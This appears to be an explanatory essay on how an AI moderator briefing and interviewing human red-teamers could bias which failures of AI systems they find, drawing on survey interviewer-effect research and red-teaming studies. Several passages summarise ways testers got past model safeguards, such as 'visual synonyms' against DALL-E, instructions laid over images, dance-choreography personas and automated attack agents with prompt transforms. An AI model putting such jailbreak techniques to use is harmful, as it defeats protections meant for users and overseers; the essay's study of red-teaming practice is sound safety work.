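# How an AI moderator can influence what human red-teamers find in AI systems

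## AI moderators, red-teaming and interviewer influence

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Human testers do much of this work, and somebody has to brief them, ask them what they saw and write up the results. A language model can do all of these jobs, and a model in that role is an AI moderator. Its role is roughly that of an interviewer in a survey. Survey researchers have worried for about a century that interviewers influence the answers they collect, and an AI moderator may similarly influence which failures the testing identifies.

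The classic example of interviewer influence comes from "Contagious Bias in the Interview", a short 1929 article by the American sociologist Stuart Rice. Several interviewers had asked destitute men how they became destitute, and the reasons the interviewers recorded reflected their own convictions. A prohibitionist tended to blame drink, while a socialist tended to blame industrial conditions. The bias was "contagious" because the men's own explanations leaned the same way, so the interviews had changed what the men said and not only how the interviewers recorded it.

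### What red-teaming is and who does it

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. AI companies later adopted the practice from computer security.

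OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for doing so. First, outsiders find new risks. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can talk, found cases in which it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Second, outsiders find ways around safeguards. Testers of DALL-E got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms" (descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones). Third, they know things about medicine, law or regional politics that a developer's staff may not. Fourth, their independence makes the results easier to trust.

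Microsoft set up an in-house red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Its members play scammers and other attackers, but they also play ordinary users, who can run into many failures by accident. The team found that simple tricks written by hand often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, which is one reason a person typing messages to a chatbot counts as a serious test.

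Both accounts are companies' descriptions of their own practice, and neither includes a controlled comparison of different ways to run a session. They are therefore good evidence of what happens in red-teaming but weak evidence of what works best. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming as a field has narrowed to flaws in single models and neglects the people and organisations around them. They also note that most testing still happens in English.

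### A session, from the briefing to the written record

Suppose an online shop wants to test a customer-service chatbot, the target, before customers use it. Unknown to the shop, the chatbot invents refund rules. It also reveals another customer's data, such as a delivery address, if asked in the right way, and it gives worse answers to people who write in dialect than to people who write in the standard language. Each of these is a failure type, meaning a class of bad behaviour by the target.

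Testers receive much of their direction before they start. At OpenAI, internal teams generally draw up the initial list of areas to test, because they have seen the early evaluation results, and outside testers then refine or expand it. The instructions may describe the target and its safeguards, explain the interface, list the priority risks and set out how to document a finding. Ahmad and colleagues write that testers doing exploratory work often get open-ended instructions and can test as they choose. More structured campaigns specify the domains and the threat models (who might do what harm to whom) in advance.

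A language model can turn such a document into a conversation. It can explain the shop's chatbot to a tester, answer questions and offer an example. The example may cause problems, though. If the moderator illustrates the task with a customer who wants a refund for worn shoes, the tester will already be thinking about refunds before sending the first message.

Once the tester starts talking to the target, even the screen layout has some influence. In OpenAI's experience, a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling tool steers testers into specific tasks. A moderator in a side panel can do more than the layout can, because it can propose the next attempt, suggest a different wording, or ask whether the tester is ready to move on.

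Small differences in method can determine whether testers find a weakness. In one Microsoft operation, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers laid the instructions over a picture. A tester who tried only typed requests might have concluded that the model was safe.

Testers answer questions after an attempt or at the end of the session, such as what they saw, why it bothered them and what they had tried before that. OpenAI has used an interface that puts pre-specified questions next to the target's outputs. A language model can also base each question on the tester's last answer. It may follow an interview guide, a list of topics and questions that its operators want it to cover. This technique is already used outside red-teaming. In Anthropic Interviewer, for example, a language model conducts research interviews.

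Finally, a moderator can influence the record of findings. A typical entry at OpenAI contains the prompt and the target's reply, the category of the finding, a risk level, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. The moderator can draft all of these. It can also merge two findings that look alike, pick the nearest category when none fits, or leave out a remark that seems minor. If a tester mentions that the chatbot was "a bit short" with a customer writing in dialect, whether the shop hears of it depends on the write-up. The company then uses the record to decide which findings fall under its existing policies and whether the others call for a new one.

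### Interviewer effects, leading probes and demand characteristics

An interviewer effect is a systematic difference in answers that depends on who or what asks the questions. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) separates two forms of it. One is bias, where something about the interviewers pushes answers in one direction, and the other is variance, where interviewers differ from one another, so the result depends partly on which one conducted the interview. The causes range from an interviewer's age, sex or tone of voice to behaviour such as misreading a question or failing to stay neutral.

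Interviewers commonly lose neutrality when they ask probes, which are follow-up questions that seek more detail or clarity. A leading probe suggests an answer or assumes something the respondent has not said. If a tester reports that the refund answer "seemed odd", a neutral probe is "What seemed odd about it?" A leading probe is "So it made up a rule?", and a tester who had merely found the tone strange may well agree. Standardised interviewing, the usual method in surveys, is designed to prevent this. Interviewers read questions exactly as written, record answers as given, and follow up inadequate answers without steering towards any particular reply. Olson and colleagues add that survey organisations vary widely in how strictly they train and monitor interviewers to do this.

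Demand characteristics are cues from which participants infer what researchers expect, leading them to adjust their behaviour. The psychologist Saul Rosenzweig described the idea in 1933, before the term existed. He warned that participants spend much of an experiment guessing its purpose and wondering how the experimenter will judge them (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997, *People Studying People*). A tester who guesses that the shop is worried about refunds may look for refund failures simply to be helpful.

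The cues can be very slight. Rosnow and Rosenthal also retell the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans did worse when he wore blinders, when the questioner was farther away, and when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was responding to tiny movements that his questioners made without noticing. A moderator in a chat window can't give physical cues, but the order of its questions and the warmth of its replies could convey the same kind of information. Pfungst's finding about questioners who did not know the answer is the most useful one here, because a questioner who does not know the expected answer cannot reveal it.

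The early evidence on the size of such effects is more mixed than Rice's story suggests. The most thorough early study, *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), came out of more than five years of work at the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago. Its researchers looked for answers that shifted towards the interviewer's own opinions and mostly did not find them. They also argued that some earlier studies had overstated the problem, partly because those studies had not assigned interviewers to respondents at random.

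Interviewers' expectations about the answers seemed to matter more than their own beliefs. In one experiment that NORC describes, Stanton and Baker hired five professional interviewers to test how well 200 students remembered a set of geometrical symbols. Each interviewer had a partly false answer key, and the results differed significantly according to what the key had led the interviewer to expect. Two later attempts to reproduce this failed, so the result is shaky. It still suggests that an AI moderator's expectations about what the target will get wrong may matter, even if its opinions about refunds probably don't.

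Interviewer influence also depended on the kind of question. In NORC's surveys, answers to fixed-choice opinion questions varied relatively little between interviewers. In Denver, however, four of six tests on the interviewers' own ratings of people and their homes found differences that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times, and some open-ended questions also gave different results for different interviewers. Red-teaming records rely heavily on free description and severity ratings, so the low variation on fixed-choice questions is only limited reassurance. All of these results come from surveys and experiments with human interviewers, though, and none of the respondents was trying to make a system fail.

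### Why a search is not a survey

Survey researchers estimate opinions in a population, so an interviewer effect gives them a wrong percentage. Red-teamers search for failures. The shop wants to know whether its chatbot ever invents rules, not what share of testers dislike its refund answers. One good transcript is enough to show that it does, but twenty sessions without a data leak do not show that it never leaks data. A moderator's influence therefore changes which failures testers find or miss. Such a change is steering when the moderator causes it, rather than the target.

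A moderator can help testers by steering them away from attacks that are unlikely to be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read text in an encoding such as base64, which turns ordinary words into meaningless-looking strings of characters, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. But session time is limited, and a moderator can misjudge how testers should use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also insist that red-teaming differs from running a safety benchmark, because benchmarks measure known kinds of harm while red teams help to define new ones. A moderator that keeps every tester on a list of familiar harms would make red-teaming much more like running a benchmark.

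It helps to split what a session yields into parts. The bookkeeping below is a home-made device with invented numbers, and not a published model:

chance that a session yields a failure type = t × s × r

Here, t is the chance that the tester tries to elicit that type of failure, s is the chance that the attempt exposes it, and r is the chance that an exposed failure is recorded.

| Failure type | t (tried) | s (exposed) | r (recorded) | t × s × r |
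|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents refund rules | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Worse answers to dialect speakers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The target is equally weak on both problems (s is 0.5 in each row), yet a session is six times as likely to yield an invented rule as to reveal worse service to dialect speakers. Most of the gap comes from what testers try (0.8 against 0.2, a factor of four), and the rest from what gets into the record (a factor of 1.5). The value of r is lower for dialect because worse service shows only when someone compares two replies, and a summary that treats each conversation separately will tend to miss it, whereas anyone who knows the shop's real policy can spot an invented rule in a single reply.

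Over 20 such sessions, the shop would expect about seven reports of invented rules and about one of the dialect problem. If the sessions are independent, there is a 29 per cent chance (0.94 to the power of 20) that the dialect problem never appears.

The shop sees only the reports. Someone who assumed that testers had tried and recorded both failure types equally often, with t at 0.8 and r at 0.9, would have to set s at about 0.08 to explain the dialect figure. They would conclude that the chatbot copes fairly well with dialect, when they had underestimated s by a factor of six. The value of s depends on the tester's method as well as the target. Microsoft's testers got very different results from the same model depending on whether they used text or pictures, so a moderator can raise s by suggesting a better method or lower it by suggesting a worse one.

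Gaps like this can affect testing after the session ends. OpenAI turns human testers' prompts into automated evaluations that it can rerun. For DALL-E 3, Ahmad and colleagues explain, the company used testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 generate more from them. If the sessions never produce a dialect failure, there is no seed for it, and later tests may well miss it too.

Nobody can yet estimate t and r from a direct comparison, because no one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns human red-teamers to AI and human moderators. The existing evidence comes from surveys, AI interviews with ordinary respondents, simulated testers, and studies of human red-teamers that varied something other than the moderator.

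## How instructions and suggestions decide what testers try

Testers cannot report a failure they never try to provoke, so a moderator's earliest influence is on t, the chance that a session includes an attempt at a given failure type. Much of this influence comes from the opening brief. Suppose the moderator asks a tester to get "any answer that would annoy a customer" out of the shop's chatbot. The tester has to draw on experience, and someone who writes in dialect at home may well try writing to the chatbot in dialect. If the moderator instead asks for "a policy that the shop does not have", the tester will probably ask about refunds, deliveries and warranties, and has no reason to think about dialect.

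A definition of harm can exclude a type of failure. If the brief defines a bad answer as one that is false or reveals private data, worse service to dialect speakers does not count, because the answers may be true and reveal no private data. A worked example excludes nothing, but testers may copy its subject as well as its method. During the session, the moderator can also use what the tester has already found to suggest the next attempt.

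### How much real briefs differ

Instructions for real exercises vary in all of these ways. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated attackers, and sorts the differences between their instructions into thirteen dimensions. Some concern the text, such as how narrowly it names a risk, how long it is, and whether it contains examples or definitions of harm. Others concern the conditions of the exercise, such as the testers' expertise and pay, the time limit, the rules of conduct and the format for reporting a finding.

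In one exercise, Anthropic told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested topics, including a request for help with robbing a bank, but encouraged them to make up their own. In another, Meta asked for hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, defined each, and capped messages at 30 words. Two groups given these different instructions would probably find different failures in the same chatbot.

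Feffer and colleagues could analyse only published instructions. They point out that in-person exercises may also have involved clarifying conversations that the final reports left out. Testers may therefore hear more than the written instructions show, especially if an AI moderator briefs them.

### An experiment on the wording of briefs

To test whether such differences matter, Feffer and colleagues took five real briefs for human testers from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each brief at three levels of specificity for each of three risk domains: autonomy harm (loss of control over one's own decisions or work), physical harm and psychological harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the least specific version named only "physical harm", the middle one named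 loss of life, and the most specific one added a request for instructions on making the poison ricin.

The same language model then played the tester. It wrote 100 attack prompts for each set of instructions, and a standard method called PAIR refined the prompts based on the target's replies. The researchers ran the attacks against five target models whose weights anyone can download. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

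Attack success was highest with the least specific briefs and lowest with the middle level, but the pattern differed between domains:

| Specificity of the brief | Autonomy harm | Physical harm | Psychological harm | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.192 | 0.146 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| Medium | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| High | 0.153 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.173 |

The recovery at high specificity comes entirely from psychological harm. In the other two domains, success fell steadily as the brief became more precise. Safeguards may explain this decline. For GLM-5.2, one of the better-defended targets, the failure rate on physical harm dropped from 0.139 with the broad brief to about 0.05 with either of the narrower ones. Feffer and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's safeguards, which catch explicit requests for something deadly more easily than the vaguer prompts that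 a broad brief produces.

Attacks succeeded more often when the brief included examples (0.217, against 0.144 without) and less often when it defined the harm (0.151, against 0.187 without). These opposite effects are a little surprising, since examples and definitions both make an abstract risk more concrete. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may lead to prompts that the model refuses. Attacks also succeeded more often with short and long briefs (0.180 and 0.192) than with medium-length ones (0.149).

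The risk domain named in the brief affected attack success almost as much as which model was under test. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical shift from one risk domain to another (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by about 1.24. A typical shift from one target to another multiplied them by about 1.31. If 17 per cent of attacks succeed to begin with, these factors would raise the figure to roughly 20 and 21 per cent.

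That near-tie depends on the choice of targets. When Feffer and colleagues added a proprietary frontier model that was much harder to attack, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. On the same scale, a typical shift between targets then multiplies the odds by about 5.7. The comparison holds for five fairly similar open-weight models, and the figure of 1.24 is a rough estimate because it is based on only three risk domains.

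### From simulated attackers to human testers

The attackers in this experiment were language models, and they sometimes misread their instructions in ways that few people would. For example, a brief about copyright and other intellectual property led the attacker to request a harmless brown and white logo for a coffee shop. Human testers can also get bored or wonder what the organisers really want, which the simulation does not include. Feffer and colleagues present the work as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

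The results on examples and definitions have a further weakness, because the researchers did not add or remove them at random but kept them as they appeared in the original briefs. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute briefs contained examples, and only the Meta and AI Security Institute briefs contained definitions. Other features of those briefs could have produced the same differences. For instance, Meta's brief also had rules against openly offensive wording and long messages, and either rule could lower the success rate by itself.

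A repeat of the experiment with a stronger attacker did not settle this. The differences were in the same direction, but neither examples nor definitions had a statistically significant effect once the analysis accounted for other differences between the five briefs (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182). Both effects were highly significant without that adjustment. With so few briefs, it is hard to separate the effect of an example from the effect of the rest of the brief. A cleaner test would use one brief and remove the example for a randomly chosen half of the testers.

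Feffer and colleagues did deliberately assign briefs that differed in specificity, but the more specific briefs sometimes changed the subject too. The broad autonomy brief concerned people's control over their own decisions, and attackers asked the target, for example, to refuse a user's edits. The narrower versions concerned intellectual property, and attackers asked for disguised copies of famous novels. Part of the apparent effect of specificity therefore probably comes from the change in topic.

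The effects on any single attempt are also small. Specificity, length, examples and definitions together explained about 6 per cent of the variance in outcomes (a marginal R² of 0.062). Including the differences between domains, briefs and targets raised this to about 10 per cent. The rest presumably comes from the wording of individual prompts and from chance.

The choice of measure matters more than any of this to the question of what testers try. Attack success rate is closer to s, the chance that an attempt exposes a failure, than to t. The brief set the subject of the attacks, and the researchers counted how often the attacks worked but not how many different failures the attackers went after. An example could raise the success rate and still make every tester attempt the same thing.

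Some of the published attack prompts hint at how instructions affect what testers try. In one comparison, the target, domain and specificity stayed the same and only the original brief differed. The version derived from Gray Swan's security exercise led to a prompt that cast the target as a forum moderator searching for distressed users, while the version derived from Anthropic's brief led to one that cast it as a therapist with a client. The most specific intellectual-property briefs asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Some of the resulting prompts named that novel, while others used *The Lord of the Rings* or "The Raven" instead. Simulated testers can evidently copy the subject of an example, but they do not always do so, and there are too few published prompts here to show how often they do.

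Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never instructed to look for. This is their broadest conclusion, and it hardly depends on the statistics. If the shop's brief covers only refunds and data leaks, a report with no dialect failures is very little evidence that the system handles dialect well.

### Suggestions during a session

Testers receive a brief once, but a moderator in a side panel can keep offering ideas. The closest evidence on how human red-teamers respond to such suggestions comes from *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interface built around invented characters, or personas. The tester describes a persona, such as a product designer or a spy, and a language model rewrites a test prompt as that person might have written it. The tester can then edit the result or ask for suggestions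 for further changes.

Eleven practitioners who evaluate or red-team AI systems at work tried it. They spent about ten minutes writing attacks by hand, ten minutes with a tool that offered fixed risk categories and attack styles, and half an hour with the personas. All eleven edited prompts in response to the AI's suggestions. One used the idea of presenting a request as choreography for a dance performance to get past the target's safeguards. Another adapted a suggestion about a persona's technical skill, making the persona a researcher who lacked technical support and was short of time. Several participants said the suggestions were most useful when they were stuck.

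The suggestions seem to have led these testers to try directions they would otherwise have missed. A moderator that reminded the shop's testers about dialect could raise t in the same way. But the study can't show whether the suggestions widened the search across the whole group. Deng and colleagues recruited participants through their own network, had everyone use the tools in the same order, and had no comparison group. They also did not measure whether the testers' attacks became more alike, which could happen even if each of the eleven felt they were exploring new ground, because the same model was guiding them all.

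A moderator that tells testers to write as themselves may get milder attempts than one that asks them to play a fraudster. Participants who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content than those who described somebody else. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one explained. The participants chose the perspective themselves, so this evidence is only suggestive.

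Deng and colleagues also tested the method with AI attackers in place of people, and in that test they did measure variety, based on how few words the attack prompts shared. Without personas, the average success rate was 0.153 and the variety score was 0.592. Using a "historical revisionist" persona for every prompt raised success to 0.257 but lowered variety slightly, to 0.580. A "political strategist" persona also raised success and lowered variety further, to 0.553. When a model generated new expert personas to suit the prompts, success and variety were both higher than without personas, at 0.223 and 0.632.

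Some tools go further and choose the method themselves. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent built by their security company, Dreadnode. An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack strategies and more than 450 "transforms", which rewrite a prompt in another form, such as a code or a foreign language. It also chooses how to score the replies, runs the attacks and writes up the findings. If the operator is unsure where to start, the agent can recommend a strategy. For an unfamiliar target, it favours two methods that keep refining a prompt, and for a target that resists single messages, it favours longer conversations that escalate gradually.

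In the company's own demonstration, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout model on 68 goals in about three hours, without anyone writing code. It used three attack strategies and five transform settings, one of which left the prompt unchanged. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85 per cent, although only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5 per cent) made the model comply fully. They did not compare the agent's choices with human experts' choices, so it is unclear whether the three strategies were good or merely the ones the agent tends to pick.

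The operator of such an agent still decides what to look for, so the agent mainly influences which testing methods are used. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted the same division of labour after that year's DEF CON hacking conference. Automation made testing prompts much less tedious, but it could not determine which kinds of flaw users should test for. The two roles are harder to separate when a type of failure depends on a particular method. For example, Dreadnode's catalogue includes rewriting prompts in dialect. A shop that asks for a general check of its chatbot will get a dialect test only if the agent selects one or somebody thinks to request it.

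### Do AI suggestions make people's ideas more alike?

No study seems to have measured how instructions and suggestions affect what human red-teamers try, so the best evidence comes from experiments on creative work. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and brakes, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group worked without AI, and another could chat freely with GPT-4.1. In the other three, people first wrote down their own idea, and the model then rewrote it, offered suggestions or asked questions about it, depending on the group.

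To measure variety, the researchers converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated its distance from the average idea in the group. Between people's first and final ideas, the average distance fell by 0.09 when the model rewrote ideas and by 0.03 when it made suggestions, but rose by 0.07 when it asked questions. Maier and colleagues also read a sample of 20 conversations from each group. In the rewriting group, 90 per cent of people accepted the new version. In the suggestion group, most people added only minor details or nothing, and much of what they added was already in the suggestion.

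This is a reason for a moderator to ask "Who else might use this chatbot?" rather than say "Try asking about a late refund." But the questions may not explain the whole difference, because the question group also received facts about what car sensors can do and analogies from other fields, which could have led to new ideas by themselves. And the final ideas of people who had chatted freely with GPT-4.1 were just as varied as those of people who had answered questions.

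The harm from suggestions is also less certain than the harm from rewriting. In a second experiment, 640 people thought up products for university students, and variety stayed high even with suggestions. A drop of 0.03 in one task is weak grounds for banning suggestions from red-teaming, but it suggests that testers' feeling that an idea was their own is a poor guide to whether the group is trying a wider range of ideas.

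*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but the ideas were more alike across the group because the model had proposed similar things to different people. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, note that ideas from independent sessions with a language model tend to be less varied than ideas from independent people. Ten testers who each ask the moderator for one suggestion in separate conversations may therefore receive far fewer than ten distinct ideas.

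Ideas seem to stay more varied when people choose the problem and leave only the solution to the AI. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people working without AI had the most varied product ideas. The second-best approach kept the problem a person had identified and asked a model for a different solution. In red-teaming, the tester would pick the failure type and the moderator would suggest ways of provoking it, so the moderator would act on s and leave t mostly alone. But none of these participants was red-teaming. A product designer needs one good idea, whereas a red team needs its attempts to cover many different failures, so a loss of variety that hardly matters to the designer could harm the red team's work.

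### When a moderator follows the last success

Even a moderator with a wide range of ideas can narrow a session by advising testers to follow up whatever has just worked, which sounds sensible. Dheekonda and colleagues give a similar instruction as an example of how an operator might direct their agent: "focus where we saw partial failures."

Suppose a session with the shop's chatbot allows ten attempts. Left alone, the tester tries refunds with a probability of 0.5 each time, dialect with a probability of 0.1, and something else the rest of the time. In half of the refund attempts, the chatbot invents a rule, which is an immediately obvious success. No other attempts, including those with dialect, give an obvious success. With these made-up numbers, the chance that the tester tries dialect at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

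Now suppose a moderator responds to every success by asking for a variation on it, and the variations also work because the tester has just found a wording that does. After the first invented refund rule, the tester never leaves refunds, so they try dialect only if they choose it before then. On each attempt, the chance of choosing dialect is 0.1 and the chance of a first refund success is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The probability that the tester ever tries dialect is therefore at most 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.25), or about 0.29, however long the session lasts.

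| How the tester chooses the next attempt | Chance of trying dialect in 10 attempts | In 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Follows each success; 9 in 10 variations work | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Follows each success; every variation works | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Doubling the length of the session helps a tester who chooses freely, but it does almost nothing in the last row, because the tester spends the extra time on refunds. It helps somewhat more in the middle row, where a variation occasionally fails and the tester can choose freely again.

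A tester who chooses freely can expect 2.5 invented refund rules in ten attempts, while one who follows the stricter kind of moderator can expect about 7.2. The visible attack success rate therefore rises from 25 to 72 per cent, even as t for dialect falls by more than half. Anyone who compared moderators by attack success rate would prefer the one that makes the dialect problem less likely to be reported. If s and r for dialect are still 0.5 and 0.6, and each session includes at most one dialect attempt, the chance that 20 independent sessions produce no report of the problem rises from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

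Repeating a success has some value because a chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next. CSET reports that participants at DEF CON 2024 had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. With three or four variations on an invented refund rule, the shop might learn how often customers will run into it. A seventh probably adds little and takes time the tester could have spent trying dialect.

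Designers of automated red-teaming already know this problem, and some of their methods search for attacks that are both successful and different from one another so that one productive trick does not dominate. In PersonaTeaming, Deng and colleagues have the program switch to a new persona when it scores the same as the current one. In their experience, this stops the search from settling on a single high-scoring persona. But the rule only breaks ties, so a persona that keeps scoring higher than the others stays in use.

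## How people answer when the questioner is an AI

At the end of a session with the shop's chatbot, the moderator asks, "How well did the chatbot deal with your questions?" The wording is neutral, but the tester's answer may still depend on who seems to be asking. A tester may try less hard for a machine than for a person, or may be more willing to tell a machine about a mistake. A tester who thinks the moderator and the chatbot come from the same company may hold back criticism. These reactions mainly affect r, the chance that an exposed failure gets recorded.

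People's answers about job satisfaction can change with the questioner. In Britain in 2024, 14 per cent of people told a face-to-face interviewer from the Skills and Employment Survey that they were dissatisfied with their job, while 23 per cent said so in a parallel online survey. Francis Green, who worked on the survey, thinks this is because people give a more favourable picture when another person is asking. Sarah O'Connor reports the figures in a Financial Times column, which The Irish Times carried as *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026). The job survey did not involve AI, and O'Connor takes most of her evidence on AI from small trials by Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

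### The wish to be a good participant

The psychologist Martin Orne, who coined the term "demand characteristics", argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) that volunteers want a study to succeed and want to be "good subjects". They therefore work out what the experimenter hopes to find and tend to behave in ways that support it, largely without realising.

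Orne first noticed how far this cooperation went when he tried to find a task that people would refuse to do. Participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. An experimenter took their watches and promised to return "eventually". After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants read instructions on a card to tear up each finished sheet and start the next one, and still continued for several hours. Afterwards they explained that it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group.

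A more careful experiment concerned sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with very little to see or hear. Orne and Karl Scheibe suspected that alarming preparations for such experiments caused some of the reported effects. They left participants for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group had a red "panic button". The other, of ten people, had no button and were told they were only the control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction Orne and Scheibe had predicted, and the overall difference was significant (p = 0.001). Neither group had undergone sensory deprivation, so the difference came from what participants believed about the experiment.

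Red-teamers know that the organisers want failures, so a tester who wants to be helpful will try to supply some. Orne suspected that cues influence people most when they convey an experiment's purpose without being obvious, because people who are fully aware of an expectation may overcorrect to be honest. If he was right, a moderator that openly asks for failures may do less harm than one that only seems more interested in refunds than in dialect.

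### Criticising a computer to its face

People usually give kinder answers when interviewers ask about themselves than when somebody else asks about them. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. Thirty people worked with a text-based computer tutor that presented facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. They then rated the tutor's performance, answering on the same computer, on another identical computer or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than either of the other groups. A second study of 30 people found the same pattern with a computer that used a voice.

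The effect looked large, but the original experiment had only about ten people in each group. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the original averages as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, on an index that combined 21 ratings. When Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, the average was 5.7 in both groups, and the difference in uniformity also disappeared. An earlier paper, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, described a study in which 25 people tried handheld computers or a smartphone and listed more dislikes, not fewer, when the device was present.

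Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new. If so, people might still be polite to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that they will be, but does not test it. Heyselaar also mentions that participants may now assume all computers share data through the cloud, in which case they could have been equally polite on both machines.

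That possibility matters if the shop's chatbot and the moderator run on models from the same developer. A tester who sees one company's AI asking about itself may soften the answer, while one who sees two separate programs has little reason to be polite, like someone rating the tutor on a different computer. Later research found that Japanese users who had been helped by one computer returned the favour to a second computer of the same brand, but not to one of a different brand. It is unknown whether red-teamers do anything similar, and the failed replication is a good reason not to assume they do.

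### When people tell a machine more

Politeness concerns what people say about the machine. There is better evidence that a machine helps when people are asked for answers that could embarrass them. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants deferred more to the interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it, when they believed it was human than when it was a computer. *It's only a computer* (2014) applied the idea to clinical interviews, predicting that people would be less afraid to disclose things to a "virtual human", an animated character on a screen.

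In a companion experiment that year, Gale Lucas and colleagues had such a character conduct health-screening interviews. They led some participants to believe that a person was controlling it and others that it was automated. Participants who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosure and less effort to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Believing that no person was behind the character seems to have caused these differences.

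Research with language models is less conclusive. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one on subjects such as personal finances and crime. But nobody in the first wave of the study was more comfortable with the AI, and only six people in the second wave were. Feeling comfortable also doesn't necessarily mean revealing more. O'Connor reports that, in Nesta's experience, some people found an AI less judgmental and found it easier to share experiences without having to look someone in the eye. People whose first language was not English said much more to the AI, in their own language, than they had in face-to-face interviews. The shop's dialect speakers could conceivably benefit in a similar way, provided that the moderator understands dialect.

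Other people, who were suspicious of AI, told Nesta's AI less, keeping their answers short or blunt. In the early trials, some participants even used ChatGPT to look for the "right" answers. In Lucas and colleagues' experiment, people also disclosed less when they thought a person was controlling the character. Both studies suggest that a machine loses its advantage, and may even become a disadvantage, when people suspect somebody is watching through it.

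Red-teamers have good reason for that suspicion, because the developer's staff will read the record and a paid tester may hope for more work. None of these studies varied who would read the transcript, so we can't tell from them how much suspicion it takes to reverse the effect. A more human-like moderator might also weaken the advantage. Tourangeau (2001) discusses evidence that a voice or other human-like cue can make people answer a computer as they would a person, although Heyselaar lists a later study by Tourangeau and colleagues among those that found no such effect.

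### How much effort people make

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to either an AI or a human interviewer for a text-chat interview about asking for help with their studies. Both used the same guide and interface, and the students knew which interviewer they had. The AI, a small 7-billion-parameter model, asked more than twice as many questions per interview and obtained about 65 per cent more text. Individual answers were longer with human interviewers, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Students skipped questions 22 times, all in the AI group.

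Students may find it easier to ignore a machine's question than a person's, but they may also have skipped questions because the AI asked so many. Guven and colleagues acknowledge that knowing who was asking could have changed the answers in either direction. To isolate the effect of the questioner's identity, an experiment would have to keep the questions the same and change only who participants believe is asking, as Lucas and colleagues did.

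A second study, *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people can give an AI answers of the usual length but with less detail. A voice-based AI interviewed 15 students, and then a researcher asked them about the experience. The students described feeling less social pressure with the AI but also less inclination to elaborate. Yet their median answer was 18.4 words long with the AI and 18.6 with the researcher. The two conversations had different subjects and purposes, so this was not a controlled comparison.

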